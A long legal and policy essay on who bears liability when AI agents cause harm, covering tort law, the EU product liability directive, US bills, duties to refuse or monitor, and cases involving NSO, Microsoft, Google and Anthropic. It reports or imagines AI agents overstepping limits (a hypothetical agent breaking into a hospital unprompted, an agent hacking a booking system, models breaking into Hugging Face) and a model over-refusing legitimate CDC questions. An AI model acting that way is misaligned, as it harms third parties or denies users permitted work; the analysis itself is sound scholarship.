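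Under OpenAI's design, a classifier would have processed the request, and a company engineer might have helped the analysts set up the system. The victims' lawyers would ask what OpenAI's staff knew and why nobody intervened. OpenAI would have more to explain because it would have had a better chance of preventing the strike.

A developer that wants military customers may not be able to keep them just by handing over the model and staying out of the network. Anthropic had done almost exactly that with Claude Gov, and the Department still excluded it over limits in the contract and in the model's training. To avoid the same treatment, a developer might have to give up those limits too, which would leave the analysts as the only people in a position to notice that the building was a hospital.

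## How does ordinary liability law divide the same harm under each arrangement?

Most customers are not governments, and when their AI agents do damage, ordinary tort law decides who pays. The first cases have been small. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and gave him someone else's place.

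In an invented example, a haulage company has an AI agent test the security of its network. The agent finds a connection to a hospital that the company supplies and, without being told to, breaks into the hospital's systems and shuts them down. Repairs and cancelled operations cost the hospital $10 million. The developer may have run the agent itself, sold the company API access, or released the weights that the company downloaded. The hospital's loss is the same in all three cases, but its chances of making the developer pay vary considerably.

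### What the hospital has to prove

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The hospital would have to prove a duty of care, a breach and causation.

Even if the developer was plainly careless, it may not have owed the hospital a duty of care. People must generally take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, but the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is much narrower. If a court decided that the agent had locked the hospital's files without damaging any property, the hospital might recover nothing. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole" and wants courts to close it by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional torts. Developers would then have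 a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if done by a person. Breaking into a hospital fits that description, but the duty is a proposed change to the law.

To prove breach, the hospital needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, such as confining the agent to the haulage company's own addresses. When a model has clearly malfunctioned, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from its behaviour alone. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can already reason this way, as when a driverless car runs a red light. The inference is strongest when one company both built and ran the agent. If the haulage company downloaded a model and altered it, a jury cannot tell from the break-in alone whether the developer's training or the company's changes were to blame.

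Causation is hardest to decide when a user deliberately does wrong. A later crime does not always excuse the person who made it possible. If a hotel leaves its master key on the front desk and a thief uses it to rob a guest's room, the hotel can be liable to the guest, because hotels guard master keys to prevent theft. But courts dismiss many such claims early, finding that the defendant owed no duty. Ramakrishnan notes that they have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that liability should attach to particular applications and not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan thinks that position is indefensible, but leaves open how much liability developers should bear for misuse.

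The haulage case is easier in this respect because nobody set out to attack the hospital. The company may have been careless in setting up the agent, but one party's carelessness does not usually excuse another's. At least in California, a 2025 statute also bars either party from arguing in its defence that the AI system acted autonomously.

A developer that hands over the weights has a better argument against liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that negligently fine-tunes a copy of a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the university should be liable, and the developer should be liable only if it had some reason to expect carelessness. The haulage company would be in the university's position if it had retrained a downloaded model to be more aggressive.

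### Should the hospital have to prove carelessness?

Under strict liability, the hospital could win by showing that the agent caused its loss. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter AI regulation, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms. Its stated purposes include giving victims a remedy without requiring them to prove negligence or a defect, which can be hard when the evidence is on the developer's servers. The draft also aims to place the cost on those who create the risk. An English court made a similar argument in 1880, reasoning that if the profits from using a dangerous machine will not cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it.

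Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. For example, a model might teach programming well enough for a novice to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, or answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used a correct answer for self-harm, it would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

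Defenders of strict liability, including the law professors Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, would have governments subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer treats a particular question, because even a developer with a large grant would save money by refusing a risky one. Only a subsidy for each useful capability would help, and no legislature is likely to design one.

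That reply is strong for information and general-purpose tools but much weaker for the hospital. Developers might make their agents slower or more cautious to avoid paying for break-ins, but the public benefits little from agents that enter strangers' networks. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability without proof of fault may be plausible when a model clearly malfunctions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about deliberate misuse and reasonable mistakes, such as a plausible diagnosis that proves wrong.

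A court could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. But that category generally excludes activities in common use, and AI development may soon be one. Courts have also tended to apply it to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them. This second limit would help a developer that sells API access or releases weights more than one that runs the agent itself, because a developer that runs the agent is the user. Still, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

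### Product or service?

American law has special rules for defective products, some of which impose strict liability. Services normally fall under negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

The leading chatbot suits have not resolved it either. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle the suit and four related cases, so the ruling remains one trial judge's decision at an early stage.

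A family filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to kill himself. Ramakrishnan's article covers events into the summer of 2026 but cites only the complaint in *Raine*, not any ruling. Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI that August, over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance.

Whether the capability is labelled a product matters less than the strictness of product law suggests. A manufacturer is strictly liable for an item that wasn't built to its design. When the design itself is at fault, many courts ask whether a safer one was reasonable, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. A product claim also focuses on the finished product. If the developer's monitoring flagged the break-in, the hospital's best complaint is that the developer's staff failed to check the alert, which negligence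 law addresses directly.

Product law also fits the three arrangements unevenly. API access is probably the best fit, because the developer repeatedly sells access to the same system. A security test that the developer performs for one customer looks like a service, and a free download may involve no sale. Product law may not apply at all to models that a developer uses only internally. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, there was no customer and nothing for sale, though negligence law could still apply. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

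### The European Union's answer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products*, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product. Its recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, make clear that this applies whether a customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring their laws into line. The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

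Claimants have to prove that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove carelessness. A court will presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, which describes many AI agents.

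The directive seems to cover a developer that builds an agent and runs it commercially for customers in Europe, even if the developer sells the work as a service. The directive does not apply to services as such, but its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use.

Developers that keep control of a product are exposed to more liability under the directive. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the "manufacturer's control". A product stays within that control while the manufacturer can still supply updates. Connected digital services that the manufacturer provides or approves also count as within its control. Since a developer can change a hosted model at any time,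 it will struggle to argue that a fault arose too late to be its responsibility.

Released weights are a harder case because the developer cannot install updates on anyone's computer, though it may still have the "ability to supply" them by publishing a corrected version. The recitals excuse a manufacturer when the owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied, but they do not clearly excuse one that never publishes a fix. The directive also counts changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" as within the manufacturer's control. A court could treat an open licence that lets anyone modify the model as consent, though it might hesitate to hold a developer liable for changes made by strangers.

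The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university lab that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. A company that releases weights to attract customers to its cloud service might not, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. The recitals describe open-source licences as letting anyone run, change and share the software. Meta's Llama licence, which has a usage policy and special terms for very large companies, does not easily fit that description. If a business builds exempt software into its own commercial product, the business, not the original author, is liable for defects in that software.

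The hospital could not recover its $10 million under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. A patient whose health suffered because the agent shut down an operating theatre could claim, but the hospital would have to rely on national negligence or contract law. If two manufacturers were liable to the patient, the patient could recover full compensation from either. A hacker's part in the attack would not reduce what the manufacturers owed.

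The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties to companies according to their role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider handles design, testing and documentation, while the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system in use. Axios reported in August 2026 that the main high-risk rules had yet to take effect.

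Under the AI Act, a developer that runs its own agent for customers is probably both provider and deployer. If the haulage company builds the agent through an API or on downloaded weights, it is the deployer and may also be the agent's provider, while the developer is the provider of the underlying model. The Act is enforced mainly through fines, but these roles can also affect compensation. The recitals to the product liability directive treat AI system providers as manufacturers. A court will presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

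### Proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI developers' liability, but several proposals would change who pays for the hospital's loss. The broadest is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House, published an outline on November 19, 2026. The act would impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A later discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The hospital's case fits that description almost exactly, though it might not if a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospital.

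Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act has a similar aim. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have discussed imposing a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That combination could leave victims better or worse off, depending on which state claims survived.

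The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would settle whether AI systems count as products by making every one a "covered product". The text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website defines "deployer" to include a developer that operates a system for someone else's use, so a company that runs its own system as a service would be both developer and deployer. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek repayment from it. An American company that builds an agent on a Chinese open-weight model could therefore have to pay for the model's faults, with little hope of recovering the money.

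Other bills would protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield them from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would offer a safe harbour to developers that publish details of a model's training data, tests, instructions and known failures, as VentureBeat describes it. Doctors and lawyers who used the model would still owe their clients the usual duty of care. Publication would help customers choose a model, but the hospital did not choose one. Under the Illinois bill, it could lose its claim because the developer had published documents that the hospital had no reason to read.

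### Dividing the $10 million

Suppose the hospital sues under state negligence law and proves that its whole loss is recoverable. If more than one party was at fault, the jury divides the fault between them. Some states apply proportionate liability, so each defendant pays only its own share. Others use joint liability in some or all cases, so the hospital can collect the full $10 million from either defendant, which can then reclaim the other's share.

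In the developer-operated service, the jury finds the developer 70 percent at fault for letting the agent leave the haulage company's network, and the company 30 percent at fault for handing over an inaccurate list of its systems. With API access, the company is 70 percent at fault because it built the agent and switched off the approval steps, and the developer is 30 percent at fault because it ignored an alert from its own monitoring. With released weights, the result depends on whether the release was negligent. The case and these percentages are fictional, and a real jury could divide fault very differently.

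| Arrangement | Fault (developer / company) | Developer's final cost if both can pay | Developer's cost if the company is bankrupt, proportionate liability | Developer's cost if the company is bankrupt, joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-operated service | 70% / 30% | $7 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| API access | 30% / 70% | $3 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Released weights, careful release | 0% / 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
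| Released weights, negligent release | 30% / 70% | $3 million | $3 million | $10 million |

The choice between joint and proportionate liability matters most where the developer was only 30 percent at fault, as with API access or a negligent release. If the haulage company is bankrupt, joint liability makes the developer pay the full $10 million, which seems harsh for 30 percent of the fault. Under proportionate liability the developer pays $3 million, and the hospital, which was not at fault, goes without the other $7 million. Developers can ask customers to promise reimbursement, but the promise is worth nothing if the customer has no money, and it does not bind the hospital.

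The hospital does worst, recovering nothing, when a bankrupt company was running downloaded weights that the developer had released carefully. No rule for dividing fault can help, because the only party at fault cannot pay.

### What a precaution is worth

Whether the developer was at fault often comes down to a precaution it did not take. American courts frequently weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, an approach they associate with a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Suppose a developer hosts agents for many customers and faces a 4 percent chance each year of a $100 million loss to outsiders. Monitoring would cost $2 million a year and reduce the chance to 1 percent. (These figures are also invented.)

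Monitoring reduces the expected loss from $4 million (4 percent of $100 million) to $1 million. It costs $2 million, less than the $3 million it is expected to save, so a developer that refuses to pay for it is negligent under this test. If monitoring cost $5 million, the developer could reasonably do without it.

A strictly liable developer would also choose to monitor, because paying $2 million for monitoring and an expected $1 million in damages is cheaper than paying an expected $4 million in damages. But the developer would bear the remaining $1 million in expected harm, which falls on the victims under negligence if the developer monitored properly. It may therefore offer fewer agents or charge more for them.

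A developer that releases the weights cannot take this precaution, so the question becomes whether releasing them was reasonable. If the risk stays at 4 percent, release costs society an expected $4 million a year, while hosting the model with monitoring costs $3 million in total. Release is then reasonable if it brings at least $1 million a year more in benefits than hosting. It easily could, for example by letting outside researchers study the model or helping hospitals find their own security holes. But the risk may not stay at 4 percent once people can remove the safeguards. At 10 percent, the extra benefits would have to be worth at least $7 million a year.

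Courts would struggle to quantify any of this, because the benefits are spread among strangers and a developer may not know what its model can do until others have modified it. But a court can consider those benefits under negligence and not under strict liability, which is Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability.

### Does it pay to give up control?

These examples partly support the idea that less control means less liability. A developer that runs the agent has the most chances to prevent the harm and so the most ways to be negligent, while one that has released the weights carefully may owe nothing. But joint liability can make a developer with a small share of the fault pay all the damages, and the EU directive can cover a model in all three arrangements. Under the directive, control mainly affects how long the developer is liable for new defects, and the exemption for open-source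 software depends on whether it was supplied commercially.

The strongest objection is that developers could avoid liability by giving up control, a concern Nobel and colleagues raise about current law. If courts never examined the decision to release, the developer in the example could save $2 million a year by publishing its model, which would raise everyone else's expected loss from $1 million to $4 million.

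One reply is that courts can examine that decision. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence covers open-source releases and careless entrustment of dangerous models, even models without a defect. In the table, a negligent release costs the developer as much as negligently providing API access. This is the most attractive answer in principle, but the hospital would have to show what the developer should have known on the day of release, perhaps years earlier, and that a different decision would have prevented the break-in. The second point may be impossible to prove if a similar model was already available for download.

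Strict liability would avoid the first of those difficulties. The Future of Life Institute proposes that developers be strictly liable, for five years after releasing a model's weights, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. That would remove most of the advantage of giving up control. But it would make developers liable for harm by people they cannot stop, without crediting them for the public benefits of openness, and might in practice end the release of powerful models. It also might not cover a loss of $10 million, which might not count as catastrophic. The institute's separate product liability proposal is more lenient, because it would excuse the developer if someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Removing a model's safeguards would probably not meet that test, because developers know that people do it.

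A developer that gives its weights away also loses much of the income it could earn by hosting the model, which may be worth far more than the liability it avoids. The leading American developers still keep their most capable models closed, so fear of lawsuits does not seem to be pushing them towards release. The incentive to avoid liability by releasing weights is more likely to matter for a company that makes little from hosting, or for one choosing between selling a specialised hacking model itself and publishing it for others to run.

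If courts do judge releases, they will need to know what the developer learned beforehand. The hospital's lawyers could use the developer's test records against it, so the threat of a lawsuit, like the duty to warn the Army, can give developers a reason to test little. Courts can treat inadequate testing as negligence, but only if they find out about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can discourage the investigations that AI safety depends on, and that government bodies or independent experts should check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

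## When must a developer refuse, monitor or stop?

If a developer breaks into a hospital's network for a customer, many people would say it had a duty to refuse. They could mean that the law prohibited the break-in, that the developer must pay for the damage because it went ahead, or only that it was free to say no and should have. These claims rest on different rules and have different consequences.

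| What people may mean | Where the rule comes from | What happens if the developer goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The law prohibits the work | Criminal law, licensing rules and sanctions | The government can prosecute or fine the developer, even if the work harms nobody |
| The developer is liable if it fails to refuse | Negligence and other torts, including secondary liability | The people harmed can claim compensation |
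| The developer is free to decline | The general freedom to choose customers, and the contract | Nothing in law, though staff, customers or investors may object |

A deliberate break-in supports all of these claims. A developer that sells API access to a stranger who then attacks a hospital may have committed no crime and owe no damages, even though it could have refused the sale.

### What the law prohibits

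The federal hacking law under which WhatsApp sued NSO also carries criminal penalties, and following a customer's instructions is no defence. The law exempts lawfully authorised investigations by American police and intelligence agencies, but not those by foreign agencies. Federal law also punishes anyone who intentionally helps someone else commit a federal crime. A developer that leaves the hacking to its customer can therefore still be guilty if it knows the plan and intends to help.

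Licensing rules, such as those on defense services, can prohibit work that hurts nobody. A licence may also have conditions, so a developer that started lawfully may have to stop if the customer asks for more than the licence allows.

An agent is free to disobey unlawful instructions, so a customer could not successfully sue a developer for declining to commit a crime. But this freedom does not oblige the developer to refuse. If the customer wants something lawful that the developer finds objectionable, such as a list of the people who organise the most protests, the developer needs a contract that lets it refuse.

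American law seldom requires companies to look for their customers' crimes. Online services must report images of child sexual abuse once they know about them, but the statute does not require them to search for such images. There is no general federal duty to report most other misuse of an AI model. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes Anthropic blocking attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The biology cases involved five scientists or groups of scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails were in place.

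That is largely right about detecting and blocking misuse. But it would have been a federal crime for a developer to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation develop a weapon. The same research can support a weapon or a vaccine, so a developer often has to decide whether to continue before anyone can tell whether the customer is committing a crime.

### What voluntary standards ask

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a higher standard for companies than most laws do, but do not themselves create legal obligations. Under the Principles, a company should work out whether it causes a harm to human rights, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through its products, services or business relationships.

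A company that causes harm should stop and help to repair it. A company that contributes to harm should end its own contribution, help with the repair and use its influence over the others involved. A company that is only linked to the harm should use its influence too, and consider leaving if that fails. It should first ask whether leaving would make things worse for the people affected.

A developer whose agent shuts down the hospital's network has caused the harm or contributed to it with the customer. If it sells general API access and knows nothing of the attack, it is probably only linked to the harm, though that can change. In 2017 the UN's human rights office advised that a bank that learns of abuse connected with its lending and keeps failing to act may eventually be contributing to the abuse. A host that ignores repeated warnings about an account seems to be in much the same position.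 For released weights, the principles offer less guidance and mainly call for careful checks before release, because the developer has almost no influence over people who already have a copy.

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers of 2010 grew out of the Montreux Document. In it, security companies promise not to take part in crimes such as torture, and not to use a contract, a superior's orders or a national emergency as an excuse. An association in Geneva certifies its members, monitors them and handles complaints. Some governments hire only members, so a company that breaks its promises can lose business. The code was written for guards and armed escorts, but its ban on using a customer's orders as an excuse would suit a developer that runs operations for governments.

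The standards that come closest to covering AI hacking services are those of the Pall Mall Process, which France and the United Kingdom launched in 2024. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that British intelligence believes about 100 countries have bought such capabilities, while 27 have signed the code of practice the process produced in April 2025. A developer whose agent breaks into networks for paying governments would fit the category well.

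However, the code requires little of such a developer because it is written for states. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) also describes it as "voluntary and non-binding". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* criticizes the code for not even prohibiting states from buying high-risk spyware. Britain and France are also developing guidelines for the industry, after a consultation on how companies check their customers and remedy problems.

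The guidelines seem unlikely to reach the companies that matter most. The Record reports criticism that participating firms, such as NCC Group and Thales, are not the vendors causing concern. But the guidelines could still matter to vendors that never sign them, because courts in negligence cases often treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what a careful company does.

### What the developer can check

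A developer that runs the operation itself can check every task. Before probing a hospital's network, for example, it can ask for written permission, call the hospital to confirm that the permission is real, and limit the agent to the addresses the permission covers. It should refuse if it cannot confirm the permission, because a forged one could leave it liable even if it acted in good faith.

An NSO spokesperson says in The Record's *Government and military officials fair targets of Pegasus spyware in all cases* that the company sells only to "vetted intelligence and law enforcement agencies". In 2019 NSO told David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, that its contracts require customers to use its technology to investigate and prevent crime and terrorism. It has also said it ended some customers' contracts after finding misuse.

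Outsiders cannot easily verify this because NSO does not disclose its client list. Ending contracts over misuse also implies that NSO can find out about misuse, at least once somebody complains.

Approving a customer once also does little to protect people if the vendor then accepts almost any target the customer picks. In a 2024 court filing, NSO called 93 senior government and military officials on a list of Pegasus targets "legitimate intelligence targets" because of their positions, and argued that senior opposition politicians belonged in the same category. Kaye considered this view of who may be targeted much broader than what NSO had told him in 2019.

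A developer that sells API access has too many customers to check each request by hand, so it relies on software to screen requests and on investigators to follow up the worst cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected an espionage operation this way in mid-September 2025, after some damage had been done. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

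Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. The company notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and a ban could not remove the attackers from a network they had already entered or stop them from using another company's model.

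The account is Anthropic's own, but it shows how a host can help even when it acts late. A victim that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and look for stolen data. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer would have had no accounts to ban and probably no idea whom to warn. A developer that releases weights has to make its main decision before the release, by testing what the model can do for an attacker and perhaps by offering it through an API for some months. After the release, it can still decline to help a particular user fine-tune a copy, but it cannot prevent that user from getting one.

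### What Microsoft could see and what Google may have promised

A host's ability to monitor and stop a customer also depends on what the host has promised. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) identifies the user as Unit 8200, an intelligence unit that had reportedly built the system to analyse millions of calls a day. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft had reviewed its work for Israel earlier that year and said in May that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments.

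Microsoft opened a new review after the Guardian's report, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The company's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But Microsoft does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers never looked at what the unit had stored.

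They examined Microsoft's own records instead, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. These supported parts of the Guardian's story, showing how much storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's decision suggests that a host can act without reading customers' content, by combining its business records with outside reports. But the unit had reportedly been storing calls since 2022, and Microsoft stopped it only after journalists found people willing to talk. An intelligence programme that nobody leaks could continue much longer.

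Google seems to have had less freedom to act under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including the military. Google says its normal terms of service and acceptable use policy apply, but The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government document stating that only "adjusted" terms apply and that the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue. Another document, about outside software that Google hosts for the project, rules out restrictions of any kind, including rules on permitted use.

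A Google lawyer warned executives in December 2020 that Israel could change the contract on its own, and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" over breaches of the rules on permitted uses. The Israeli finance ministry says the adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly when Google may suspend the service. If the terms lack a ban like the one Microsoft relied on, Google would struggle to argue that surveillance breached the contract, and cutting off the customer might put Google itself in breach. Google could still physically switch off the servers, but it would have given up the freedom to do so unless a law required it.

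Google had some warning of the risks before it signed the Project Nimbus contract with Israel. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report, written before the signing, which predicted that Google would not be able to control what Israel did with the technology. *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald, quotes Google's lawyers, policy staff and consultants warning that its services could be "used for, or linked to" human rights violations. A researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025) criticised the fact that the contract left Google unable to assess those risks properly. Under the Guiding Principles, Google should have insisted, before signing, on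 influence over how Israel used the technology.

### The cost of refusing wrongly

A developer's model can also refuse too much, as Anthropic's commercial model did in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency has good reason to ask about dangerous germs, but its questions can resemble those of someone who wants to spread them.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin quoted an email, from the company's later talks with the Pentagon, that described the problem as "almost resolved". She found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had been malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with how the company handled the problem. Government lawyers could still cite the refusals against Anthropic.

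The company could fix the problem because it knew who the customer was. A model given only the text of a question has to treat the CDC and a stranger alike. The hosted models that refused Hugging Face's requests after the July break-in had the same limitation.

Even an accurate classifier will flag many innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. Its classifier catches 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent customers, so about 99 percent of the flagged accounts are innocent. Suspending all of them automatically would cut off nearly 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. If an employee spent half an hour on each account instead, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours, and some attackers would finish before anyone looked at them. (These figures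 are invented.)

A developer that runs operations for 50 customers doesn't have this problem, because it can talk to each of them. An operator can check more thoroughly than a host and makes fewer mistakes when it refuses, which is another reason to expect more of it.

### Is it safer not to look?

Under *Taamneh*, a supplier that knows only in general that some customers are criminals is usually not liable for helping them. A classifier's flag probably does not change that, since almost all the flags are wrong. But if an employee reads the flagged requests and recognises an attack on a hospital, the developer becomes much easier to sue if it does nothing. A developer could therefore conclude that it is safer not to review the flags, or not to have a classifier at all.

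Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents without mentioning the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was equivalent to knowing about the rival's patent. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is very likely true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning about it, so carelessness, or even recklessness, is not enough.

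Suppose an investigator tells a manager that an account is very probably attacking a hospital, and the manager orders the team to stop reading the account's requests. That order looks like wilful blindness. Wilful blindness is much harder to establish against a developer that never built a monitoring system, because it has no belief about any particular account. Google's position under Nimbus probably falls between these cases. Its advisers warned that abuse could happen, which is different from believing that it very probably is happening. A developer can also have a good reason not to look. Some AI companies promise business customers not to keep their prompts, and a hospital that puts patients' records into a model may insist on this.

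Negligence law can penalise a developer for failing to monitor, but only if the developer owed the victim a duty of care. Knowing about a danger can help to create that duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who realises that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. An AI company is not a therapist, and courts have been cautious about extending the rule. Still, a company's lawyer might well advise against reading customers' conversations, because what the company learns could help to create a duty to act.

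Legislators have dealt with a similar problem. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's post, partly because it screened its message boards. A rival that did no screening had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post and for removing objectionable material in good faith. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host likewise does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith.

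These laws may not help AI developers much. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, and a court could decide that a model's answers are the developer's own. A new law could establish that good-faith monitoring does not by itself prove that a developer knew of a crime, as long as the developer acts promptly once an employee has confirmed one. It could also keep some of the developer's analysis out of court. A 2005 US law does this for hospitals, which can report medical errors to outside safety organisations in confidence, while the patient's original medical records remain available as evidence. A similar law for AI developers would protect their internal assessments of incidents but not the logs.

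A developer could install a cheap classifier, ignore the results and still claim the protection. Requiring prompt action reduces that risk, but a developer could employ too few reviewers to confirm any misuse, so the law would also need a standard for how soon someone must review the results. Victims may object that any secrecy makes a difficult case harder. Others will doubt that developers need more protection, since *Taamneh* and *Cox* already protect suppliers that know a good deal about misuse of their services. A narrow protection still seems worthwhile, because looking for misuse should not leave a developer worse off than ignoring it, but there is much less reason to protect a developer that has found an attack and let it continue.

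Privacy is a more serious objection, because a law that rewards monitoring also rewards reading the conversations of the innocent majority. Developers can limit the intrusion by having software screen conversations first, keeping records briefly and restricting which employees may read them. A law that required monitoring would also raise a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own. If the government compelled a developer to search its customers' conversations, a court might treat the developer as the government's agent and exclude what it found from a criminal trial.

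### Who should decide on lawful military uses?

The Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". The law already prohibited unlawful uses, so the Pentagon was objecting to refusals based on a company's own judgement. Thayer, who supports the government, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But Thayer argues that a company that becomes embedded in military systems should not keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

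This argument is strong because a legislature can forbid a military use if enough people object to it, and can hear from soldiers, lawyers and the people at risk before it decides.

The reply is that nobody has to personally do something they believe is wrong, even if it is lawful. A doctor may refuse to give the injection at a lawful execution, and the state can still carry out the sentence but has to find someone else to do it. Similarly, if a developer declines a task, the government can do the work itself or hire another company. Anthropic told Lin's court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

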